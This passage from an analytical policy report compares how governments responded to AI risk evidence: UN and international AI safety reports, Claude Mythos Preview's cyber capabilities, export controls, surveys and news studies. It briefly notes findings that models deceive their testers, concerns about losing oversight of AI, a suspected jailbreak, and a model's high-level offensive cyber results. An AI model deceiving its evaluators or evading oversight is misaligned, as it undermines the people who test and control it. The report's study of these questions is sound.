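With so many findings to choose from, every government could quote the report in support of what it already wanted.

The two reports are not independent evidence. Bengio leads both, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the earlier report's synthesis. In the earlier example, a likelihood ratio of 5 raised a government's estimate from 10 to 35.7 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 73.5 per cent, but one that only repeated the first should leave it at 35.7 per cent.

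### What governments wanted before publication

The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records what delegates said in the General Assembly on 19 June, before the UN report came out. Their statements are useful evidence of what each government hoped to hear, but they can't be reactions to the report's findings.

India's delegate accepted that AI's risks deserve rigorous examination but did not want the panel to focus only on them. The delegate asked for equal attention to how developing countries could benefit, and urged the panel to stay within its mandate and avoid "policy prescription".

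China took almost the opposite view on that last point, and its delegate hoped the report would contain practical and actionable recommendations, particularly for developing countries. China also called for open-source technology and a leading role for the UN, and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain". India and China had both aligned themselves with the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, in which the group asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". India had thus endorsed a statement that was in some tension with its own speech.

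The EU spent much of its time on the quality of the science. It asked how the panel handles disagreement, how it gathers evidence where data are scarce, and what it will do when a finding clearly calls for government action. It suggested short reports on subjects including human rights, children, the environment, cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors.

Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy. It asked for fair access to computing power and data, and for ethical rules that respect national values. The UAE asked whether the report would cover people with disabilities, humanitarian work, and AI's use of energy and water.

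No American delegate spoke.

### What governments said in Geneva

The United States, the EU and India were not among the government speakers on the first morning in Geneva, though several EU members were. An American moderated a discussion later that day, but she represented the United States Council for International Business, an association of companies.

In the United Nations transcript, the Group of 77 and China engaged most directly with the new report. The group's speaker said the evidence confirmed many concerns developing countries had raised all along, above all the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. She then asked for financing, technology transfer and help building national institutions, but did not mention deceptive models.

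China's industry minister acknowledged "unforeseen" risks and repeated that development and safety must be balanced. Most of his speech promoted China's training programmes for developing countries and Chinese open-source models, which he said had made AI much cheaper to adopt.

After Bengio warned that the current course of AI development was seriously dangerous, Saudi Arabia's communications minister complained to the same audience that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's computing power and intellectual property in AI. He urged the UN to declare AI an "existential necessity" and presented the kingdom as a partner for countries without it. He feared that future generations would not forgive governments for failing to spread the technology.

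Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, came closer to Bengio's concern. He said that AI agents can now make decisions, so people must shape AI to avoid tyranny. His remedies were wide access, Emirati investment in infrastructure in Africa and South America, and institutions such as the UN acting as custodians. He ended by calling for optimism. Qatar's minister argued that the dangers of insecure models cross borders, and wanted countries' rules to work together.

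Spain's minister gave a response closer to what the panel might have hoped for. He said that the speed of AI was multiplying cyber, biological, democratic and security risks, that the science showed that governments had a narrow window to act, and that they needed independent evaluation and shared standards. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke on the second day. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he aligned himself with an EU statement and said that AI might develop faster than anyone realised.

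The table codes statements that the United States, China, the EU, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE made on 19 June and in the first morning's government session in Geneva. The entries for the EU and India are based only on their 19 June statements.

| Actor | Finding or fact cited | Harm named | Remedy sought | Finding disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No statement | No statement | No statement | No statement |
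| China | None specific | Divided access to AI; unforeseen risks | UN leadership, open-source models, training | No |
| EU | AI advances faster than annual reports can follow | Violations of human rights; malicious use | Short reports between editions; safeguards for independence | No |
| India | None specific | Gaps in capacity, infrastructure, data and skills | Equal attention to benefits; a strict mandate | No, but it wanted less emphasis on risk |
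| Saudi Arabia | Two countries hold most computing power | A wider gap between countries | Access, investment, national control of policy | No |
| UAE | AI agents now make decisions | Tyranny; use of energy and water | Wide access, infrastructure, a role for the UN | No |

### Did anyone contest the science?

The governments in the table disagreed about which findings mattered and who should act on them, but none disputed a finding. India cared more about lost benefits than the EU did, and Saudi Arabia treated a shortage of AI as the emergency. China and the UAE wanted the UN to have a large role, while the United States had already rejected global governance. In terms of the contribution rule, these are differences in weights, costs and preferred remedies. None of the speakers gave a probability, so the statements can't show whether their risk estimates differed.

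The lack of dispute is limited evidence of agreement, because speakers often didn't address specific findings. China and India cited none, and none of the speakers in the table mentioned models that deceive their testers, which was among the most alarming results. Ministers may have accepted that result, doubted it, or never read about it.

The setting also discouraged argument. Individual countries generally had three minutes each before the organisers cut off the microphone, and ministers usually bring prepared speeches to such meetings. Few would use that time to dispute an evaluation method with forty scientists. The UN's transcripts are machine-generated and in several cases record an interpreter's words, so small differences in phrasing deserve little weight.

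The six rows are also not independent observations. India, China and the UAE all aligned themselves with the Group of 77's statement in June, and the UAE also aligned itself with the Arab Group's. A bloc's text is a compromise, and members may join it out of solidarity.

Some governments outside the comparison did raise the issue of controlling AI. In the United Nations transcript, Russia asked how humans could keep oversight of AI that helps to build its own successors, and Algeria cited expert warnings about systems that are too powerful and autonomous. Bengio replied that scientists do not yet know how to make sure AI systems follow instructions. Concern about losing control is therefore not limited to rich Western countries.

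### Is the panel independent?

Governments questioned the panel's independence. The EU pointed out that many members have ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations. Pakistan brought up the influence of large technology companies on AI research, and France asked for the panel to be independent of both power and money.

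Ressa acknowledged that members had felt pressure from governments and from a field that industry largely funds. She told the Assembly that the panel's defences include continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can see its documents or attend its meetings. Members serve as individuals, and any of them can challenge the wording of a draft. No member registered disagreement at the end of the report, though Bengio said each could do so. He added that nobody could veto what most of the others believed.

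These rules are reasonable, but describing them doesn't show how well they work. Unanimity could mean that the evidence persuaded everyone, or that members bargained away the claims they disagreed about. Ressa's account suggests some of both. She said that reaching consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, and the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, a warning in the report is fairly strong evidence, because it survived objections from people with very different backgrounds. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that a danger is small.

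A government that distrusts the panel should also ask whether any bias would lead it to understate or overstate the dangers. If industry has influenced the members, they have probably understated the dangers of its products, and their warnings deserve more weight. A government that thinks Bengio exaggerates would discount the same warnings, in both reports. Such critics could cite his remarks in Geneva, where he explained that the report makes no policy recommendations, then gave his own opinion that member states needed to "wake up" and change course.

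Suspicions of national influence are harder to settle. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, presented the findings on governance. He praised open-source AI as an opportunity for developing countries and credited China with empowering them through its cooperation with the UN. China's industry minister made similar points the same morning. Open models do help countries that can't afford to build their own, and the similarity doesn't show that Beijing influenced the report, but an American official who already distrusted the panel would notice it.

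### How well the policy documents predicted the replies

The American texts suggested that US officials would distrust evidence from the UN. Their silence on 19 June and on the first morning in Geneva is consistent with that, but it could have many other explanations. The prediction was too narrow, since the United States had already declined to back the February report, which is not a UN document. The forecast that American officials abroad would describe evidence of deceptive models as speculative remains untested, because they did not address that evidence in these sessions.

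China welcomed the UN panel in general terms, as expected. There was no unfavourable finding about a Chinese model, which would have been a harder test. China's safety framework contains a category for loss of control, but the Chinese minister did not use it in Geneva. He was speaking to foreign governments, many of them potential users of Chinese models, and a warning that models might escape control would not have helped to promote those models.

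India's request for equal attention to benefits closely matches its guidelines. The EU's concern with procedure and conflicts of interest suits a body that may have to justify legal decisions with scientific evidence. However, the EU listed a broader range of subjects than the systemic risks in the AI Act, and it did not emphasize weapons or loss of control.

The Gulf ministers offered infrastructure and partnership, which fits their commercial strategies. They were also more willing than expected to disagree publicly with Washington. Al Olama wanted the UN to help shape AI, five months after Kratsios rejected global governance. Saudi Arabia, which buys American chips, complained that two countries controlled nearly everything.

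Interests explain most of these replies as well as national outlooks do. Countries without leading AI companies asked for access, and China promoted the open models that its companies make. Comparing India and Brazil is more informative. Both are large developing countries that aligned themselves with the Group of 77's statement in June, yet Brazil's delegate called information integrity and the defence of democracy among the most urgent priorities, while India's mentioned neither. A shared interest in wider access to AI can't explain that difference. It could come from the two countries' political traditions, their recent experience, or the governments in office at the time.

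## Natural comparison: how governments responded to Claude Mythos Preview

The two scientific reports covered so much research that ministers could pick whichever parts suited them. Claude Mythos Preview gave governments a single new finding on a known date, and several of them reacted within weeks. But only a couple of governments could use the model, while the rest had to read about it.

### The announcement and the British evaluation

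Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes a programme that gave 11 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use of the model for defensive work. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

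Governments and other outsiders had to take much of this claim on trust until developers had repaired the flaws. Anthropic described some that had already been repaired. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

The announcement also combined the capability finding with a risk estimate and a political argument. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread and could have severe effects on economies and national security. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and called the new capabilities another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Chinese officials therefore learned of the model from a text that described their government as part of the threat.

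The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave governments a second source of evidence, from testers with no product to sell. Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent on expert-level challenges and also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model. It failed to complete a second simulation focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

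The testers' main caveat was that the simulated networks had no active defenders and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but they could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Each government therefore had to judge how well its own banks and power companies were defended.

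The finding also changed in some press coverage. The Indian Express reported that no previous model could complete the expert-level tasks, which leaves out the progress since April 2025 and makes the jump look bigger than it was, but the Greek newspaper To Vima included the caveat about well-defended systems. Officials had better sources than newspapers, but accounts like these added to the public pressure on them.

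The evidence also grew stronger over the spring. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed all the institute's attack simulations. A government that acted in June therefore had more reason for alarm than one that acted in April.

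### The United States: bank meetings, a voluntary scheme and an export order

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two men wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

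The British institute had not yet published its evaluation, so American officials were probably relying on their private discussions with Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he said the bankers were already in town that day. Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", although Anthropic had presented holding it back as its own decision.

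President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the unsigned draft set a voluntary 90-day government review. The signed order cut this to 30 days. The delay and the shorter period suggest that people in or close to the administration disagreed about how much to ask of developers.

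The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) never names Mythos. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Next Web called this a direct response to the Mythos crisis. The order also requires the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

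For the most capable models, the order sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select the partners that get early access.

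The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI centre already had testing agreements with developers, is only consulted. Officials had classified the problem as one of cyber defence and financial stability.

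Ten days later the government used compulsion after all. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export control directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration of the suspected jailbreak and seen only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

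Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger. But it also reported that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something the company didn't.

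The directive restricted only foreigners, although a jailbreak would be just as useful to an American criminal. This focus on nationality fits the fear of foreign adversaries in the American policy documents. But export control law is designed to limit what foreigners receive, and officials in a hurry may have used it because it was available.

The US government lifted the controls in stages, starting with American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, and Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. American officials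 had begun with a voluntary scheme, and they secured this promise within a month, after showing that they could shut the company down.

### India: from the banks to the location of the servers

India's finance minister, Sitharaman, met the country's banks on 23 April, with officials from the IT ministry, the central bank and CERT-In, the national cyber agency. The Telegraph India reported that the finance ministry wanted banks to share threat intelligence in real time and report suspicious activity immediately. M. Nagaraju, the senior official for financial services, called Mythos "a threat and opportunity for the fintech ecosystem". Anthropic's announcement also described Mythos as both, since a model that finds flaws can help repair them.

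Some Indian officials also doubted the claims. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) cites a report by the news site Moneycontrol in which unnamed sources said the government had first wanted to find out whether Mythos was a real technological leap or the claims about it were "overstated". In the theory section's terms, these officials were unsure how diagnostic the announcement was.

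Indian officials had good reason to be careful about a company's account of its own product. The research organisation Epoch AI describes other sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without causing a catastrophe, though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is weak reassurance, because attackers may need time to use a new tool and victims may not notice at once. Still, it is hard to treat the doubt as an Indian trait when critics elsewhere shared it.

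The government warned the banks despite the doubts. Better reporting of cyber incidents costs little and also helps against ordinary hackers, so it can be worth doing even if the new threat turns out to be small.

By early May the discussion had moved to sovereignty. According to Business Today, India's government reportedly asked Anthropic to host its models in the country because officials feared foreign hosting would put security, data protection and legal jurisdiction at risk. One unnamed person said advanced models would be safe for government or finance only on servers inside India or on a secure, government-approved cloud.

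Local hosting would have solved only some of these problems. It could have kept sensitive banking data under Indian law, but it would not have given India legal protection from the June directive, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. India had to rely instead on the assurance from Washington that Krishnan later reported.

### The European Union: legal duties, then access

The European Commission first responded as a regulator. In mid-April its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said the commitment included a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as quoted in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026).

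Access soon became the main issue. On 11 May Landauro, reporting for Reuters, quoted Regnier comparing OpenAI, which had offered access to a new model, with Anthropic, which had met the Commission four or five times without discussing access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted that the Commission had not used its power to designate models as systemic risks. According to IAPP, Regnier said that once the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers in the summer, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos "if needed".

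Officials also recognised that EU law might not be enough. Commission staff planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask for access. Any final decision would probably need the US government's approval, a person familiar with the plans said in a Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald, *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. By early June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing was confirmed. Regnier welcomed the offer and spoke of working with like-minded partners, including the United States.

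The export directive tested that goodwill within days. Commission spokesperson Regnier agreed on 14 June that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

The Commission then launched an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, said it included a blueprint for organising access to models, and IAPP saw similarities to Trump's executive order. The earlier prediction that EU officials would ask about compliance first was correct for the first few weeks, but it underestimated how much of the Commission's effort would go into diplomacy with a company and, indirectly, with Washington.

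### China: one think-tank author and some unnamed officials

The Chinese government said little in public at first. To Vima reported in April that neither China nor Russia had taken a public position. It cited Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who called Mythos China's second wake-up call, after ChatGPT.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) is the fullest Chinese interpretation of Mythos. Li Yan directs the President's Office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, and wrote the essay in English for China-US Focus, so it gives one author's view for foreign readers and is not a statement of Chinese policy. Li argues that the most immediate effect of Mythos is to strengthen American technological dominance and escalate "technological containment". Li says that giving the model only to the American and British governments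 and selected companies creates a club that excludes most countries. Li concludes that China needs AI it can control itself and that the world needs multilateral governance.

Li does not dispute the capability finding. The essay describes frontier models as powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence, and omits the British caveat about defended systems. Its argument about containment depends on the model being that powerful, since being denied access to a mediocre model would matter little.

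Li's claim about motive is harder to accept. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from nearly all Americans too, which a fear of misuse explains better than a plan to contain China. But Li had some grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic had written about keeping a decisive lead. The June directive, issued eight days after Li's essay appeared, made exclusion by nationality official American policy for a time. Anthropic and Li also each treated Mythos as a further reason for something their side already wanted, which was an American lead for Anthropic and China's 2023 governance initiative for Li. Jervis would have expected this from people fitting new information into existing beliefs.

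Evidence about Chinese officials is thinner. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report from August, based on unnamed sources, that they feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon against their country and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary use. If the report is right, they considered the model very dangerous and objected to being excluded, much like Indian and European officials, though the Chinese had more reason to fear an attack by the American state itself.

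### The Gulf states

In April, Bloomberg and To Vima listed reactions from several capitals, but neither quoted a central bank, cyber agency or minister in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the three governments were calm. Gulf banks use the same operating systems and browsers as banks elsewhere, and their supervisors may well have contacted them privately. The earlier predictions for the UAE and Saudi Arabia remain untested.

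### A shared alarm and separate remedies

Finance officials reacted similarly almost everywhere. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders three days after Bessent and Powell's meeting, and the Bank of England planned talks with bank and insurance executives. India followed two weeks later. Li also put finance first among the sectors at risk. Officials could worry about payment systems without sharing an American view of security, and central bankers in different countries have similar jobs. The departmental habits that Jervis described explain this similarity better than national culture does.

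These reactions were not independent, however. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was in Washington for an International Monetary Fund meeting with other finance ministers when he called the danger an unknown, unlike a familiar flashpoint such as the Strait of Hormuz. By the time Sitharaman met India's banks, regulators on three continents had already issued warnings. Some officials may have been responding as much to each other's alarm as to the model.

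The table compares whom or what officials saw as the problem and what they wanted done. The entries for China come from Li's essay and unnamed officials.

| Actor | Access to Mythos Preview in April | Main problem identified | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Hostile users, especially foreign ones | Early government access, help for defenders, then a temporary ban on foreign users |
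| United Kingdom | Yes | Weakly defended systems | Basic security measures and more testing |
| India | No | Attacks on banks; dependence on foreign hosting | Threat-sharing, access and hosting in India |
| European Union | No | Risks from powerful models; discrimination against partners | Compliance with EU rules and access through ENISA |
| China | No | Use of the model as a weapon; exclusion | Self-reliance and multilateral governance |
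| Gulf states | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

As in the replies to the scientific reports, none of these governments gave a probability for the harm.

### Did access matter more than culture?

A government that has the model can use it and decide who else should get it. One without the model has to ask for it, complain about being left out, or build its own. Explaining the responses by access requires no information about national culture, and it correctly separates the United States and Britain from India, the EU and China.

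Britain is the most useful comparison because it had access to the model even though the developer was not British. According to To Vima, it was the only state besides the United States that could use the model. British officials also held unscheduled meetings, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said they had to look closely at what Mythos meant for cybercrime. But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was fairly positive about the model, and the institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs. Neither complained about exclusion or asked for British hosting, which is unsurprising because Britain already had access.

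A state's outlook can also affect whether it gets access, though. The institute had been tracking AI cyber capabilities since 2023, and its expertise gave Anthropic a reason to let it test the model. If British governments invested in testing because of a lasting belief about how to handle dangerous technology, that belief may have helped Britain get access. Comparing only states with the same access would then hide part of the belief's influence. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States are another possible reason it got access, and there isn't enough public evidence to determine how much each contributed.

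Canada is harder to explain by access. It is also a close American ally but did not have the model, so it should have sounded more like the EU. Bloomberg and To Vima reported Canadian alarm but no demand for access or complaint about exclusion. Canadian officials may have asked or complained in private, or may have expected American banks and software companies to share their fixes.

The timing of the EU's statements suggests that interests explain them better than strategic culture does. Regnier was firm in early May, when the Commission had no access, warmer in early June, when Anthropic made an offer, and critical again on 14 June, two days after the American directive. Strategic culture changes slowly, so it would not explain three tones in about six weeks. The Commission's continuing interest in legal duties is consistent with a European outlook, but also with the job of an institution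 about to receive new powers under the AI Act.

The differences among the excluded states are the most promising evidence for culture. India and the EU were both partners of the United States with exposed banks, yet India asked for local hosting while the EU emphasised compliance and sought access for its cyber agency. Suppose an analyst is initially 50 per cent confident that a lasting belief in sovereignty influenced India's response. If the request for hosting had a 60 per cent chance with that influence and a 40 per cent chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the analyst's confidence should rise to 60 per cent. The request for access should hardly change that confidence, because almost any excluded government would have made one.

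Even that small increase may be too large. The EU expected to gain legal power over Anthropic by August. India had no comparable law on the way, so hosting may have been the best form of control its officials could hope for. China had even fewer options because Anthropic does not operate there. A strategist from almost any country might call for self-reliance in that position, as Li did.

A Chinese model with similar abilities would be a better test, because China would then decide who gets access. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. It also notes that a powerful Chinese open model, Kimi K3, had just come out without visible official scrutiny. If Beijing keeps its own equivalent of Mythos from foreigners, it will be doing what Li accused the Americans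 of, and access will look like the better explanation. If it lets the developer release the model openly despite the danger, China's professed belief in sharing AI will deserve more weight.

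## Surveys, media studies and experiments on how risk is weighed

In their replies to the scientific reports and to Mythos Preview, officials chose which points to address, and none gave a probability. In a survey, everyone answers the same question, and in an experiment, researchers can also control what people read before they answer. But most of this research covers the public, journalists or politicians in a single country, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials in Washington, Beijing or Delhi read a finding.

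### The consultation before Geneva

The closest thing to a survey of governments is the consultation that preceded the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026. The UN invited written submissions from member states, academia, companies, the technical community and civil society, and received more than 1,500, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

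Capacity-building meant helping developing countries get AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use them. The safety theme, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was broad enough to cover both a medical system that makes bad diagnoses and a model that helps someone build a weapon, so a group that put safety first may not have been thinking about catastrophe.

The word "first" may also suggest more disagreement than there was. The consultation form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, offered seven themes and let each respondent choose up to four. Respondents did not rank the themes on this question, so the theme that came first was probably the one chosen by the most respondents. If 85 per cent of governments chose capacity-building and 80 per cent chose safety, while the other groups did the reverse, the UN could have reported the same split even though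 four in five governments had made safety a priority. The press release gives no percentages, so the gap could be this small or much larger.

The form asked about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A government could believe that unsafe AI is the greatest danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can train its own officials but can't fix a foreign company's model. More capacity would also let a country remove a larger share of the risk, so a government might want it because it takes the risk seriously.

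### Government or nationality?

The UN reported a split over these priorities between governments and most other groups. If nationality decided the priorities, the main disagreements should be between countries, and the Indian government and an Indian charity should mostly agree. Governments have reason to favour capacity-building because they would receive much of the money and equipment, they run schools and hospitals that could use AI, and voters or rulers hold them responsible for economic growth. Campaigners are more likely to hear from people whom AI has harmed. These are differences in jobs, like the departmental differences Jervis described, and they should exist in most countries.

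The split could still be partly geographical. Most UN members are developing countries, so the government submissions may have come mainly from poorer countries and the other submissions mainly from richer ones. A disagreement between rich and poor countries would then look like a disagreement between governments and everyone else.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. This makes the geographical explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the regional figure combines all the groups and Asia includes Japan as well as Nepal. A breakdown of the answers by country and type of respondent would largely settle the question, because it would show whether governments disagree with their own citizens' organisations.

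Nationality clearly matters for some subjects. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their Geneva statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Tanner and colleagues report that the American official who spoke there emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Governments may also share blind spots. Aneja and Gupta criticise what they see as an assumption in the dialogue's agenda that wider access to AI is always desirable. They add that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions. Almost any government has an interest in avoiding those two subjects, whatever its strategic culture.

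The two diplomats who chaired the dialogue listed areas of emerging agreement that were closer to the governments' priorities than to everyone else's. The four areas in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The safety of AI systems is not a separate item. The chairs may have left it out because governments cared less about it, or because participants cared a great deal about it but disagreed.

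### Public concern in 33 markets

Public opinion could help explain national differences if governments follow it. In July and August 2025 the research company GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets. It asked them to rate possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports the share of Gen Z respondents, roughly those born since the late 1990s, who chose "very serious".

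The table sets some of these shares beside the main rules or policies for AI in each country.

| Country | Gen Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" | Main approach to AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | Voluntary federal testing, with binding laws in some states |
| India | 40% | Voluntary guidelines and existing laws |
| Saudi Arabia | 30% | Ethics principles |
| Germany | 24% | The EU's AI Act |
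| France | 18% | The EU's AI Act |
| Italy | 13% | The EU's AI Act |
| China | 13% | Compulsory registration and security assessment for many public services |

Young Americans and Indians were equally likely to be very worried, but India's IT minister wrote a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, while the United States declined to back it. Young people in Italy and China were equally unlikely to be very worried, though they live under very different laws. In Poland, which is subject to the AI Act as Italy is, 31 per cent were very worried, more than twice the share in Italy.

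The countries with the most worried young people in this table also have some of the loosest rules. The rules may affect how much people worry, so this pattern doesn't show that these governments ignore their citizens. Young people in China may worry less because they think the state has AI under control, while Americans may worry more because they think nobody does. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to call a national priority a serious danger. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

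GlobeScan doesn't say how many of its respondents were Gen Z. If it surveyed about 970 people in each market and a quarter of them were Gen Z, each national figure would be based on roughly 240 answers. The margin of error on the difference between two countries would be about 8 percentage points. The 27-point gap between the United States and China is much too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap between Saudi Arabia and Germany could be.

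Comparing only the "very serious" answers can also mislead, because people in some countries choose the strongest option on a scale more readily than people in others, whatever the subject. If young Indians also called most of the other problems on the list very serious, their 40 per cent would be weak evidence of particular concern about AI. An online survey is also likely to miss many poor and rural Indians.

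The question left the dangers unspecified. GlobeScan connects the results with young people's fears about jobs. A student who expects AI to take entry-level work and one who expects it to help terrorists could both have answered "very serious", though they would want different things from their governments.

### What newspapers treat as an AI risk

The news may influence which dangers people have in mind. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared English-language coverage of AI in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched a global news database for 40 keywords and found 178,172 articles from established news sites, but could download only 31,252 because many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified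 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. The researchers used language models to summarise the harms in these articles and sort them into categories from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, but they made up a much smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Human-computer interaction risks received comparatively little attention.

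Indian and American newspapers emphasised different harms, but young people in the two countries were equally likely to call AI's dangers very serious. They may be similarly worried but fear different things. This is only a guess, because the two studies covered different years and neither asked people what they had read. Many Indians also get their news in Hindi, Tamil or another Indian language, which the newspaper study did not cover.

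The method may have distorted the comparison in at least two ways. The researchers took 31 of their 40 keywords from articles in The New York Times, so one American newspaper's coverage of AI influenced which articles they found elsewhere. They also found an effect of AI in 77 per cent of a random sample of 300 articles they read, whereas GPT-4o identified effects in only 67 per cent of the full collection. The model probably missed some relevant articles. If it missed more in one country than in another, part of the national difference could be an error.

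The American results give some reason to doubt that a country has a single outlook on AI risk. Right-leaning outlets reported most on malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. The Trump administration's policy documents, which warn about adversaries, match the right-leaning coverage, so an analyst who read only those documents could mistake a Republican view of AI risk for a national one.

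The earlier comparison of parties within a country was meant to detect this kind of partisan split. But the study by Allaham and colleagues did not include China, any EU member or any Gulf state, so it can't show whether opinion is equally divided there.

### When people read the same evidence

In the surveys and the news study, people may disagree because they have seen different evidence. Experiments can rule out that explanation. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues, reports a set of experiments based on the answers of 954 Danish politicians.

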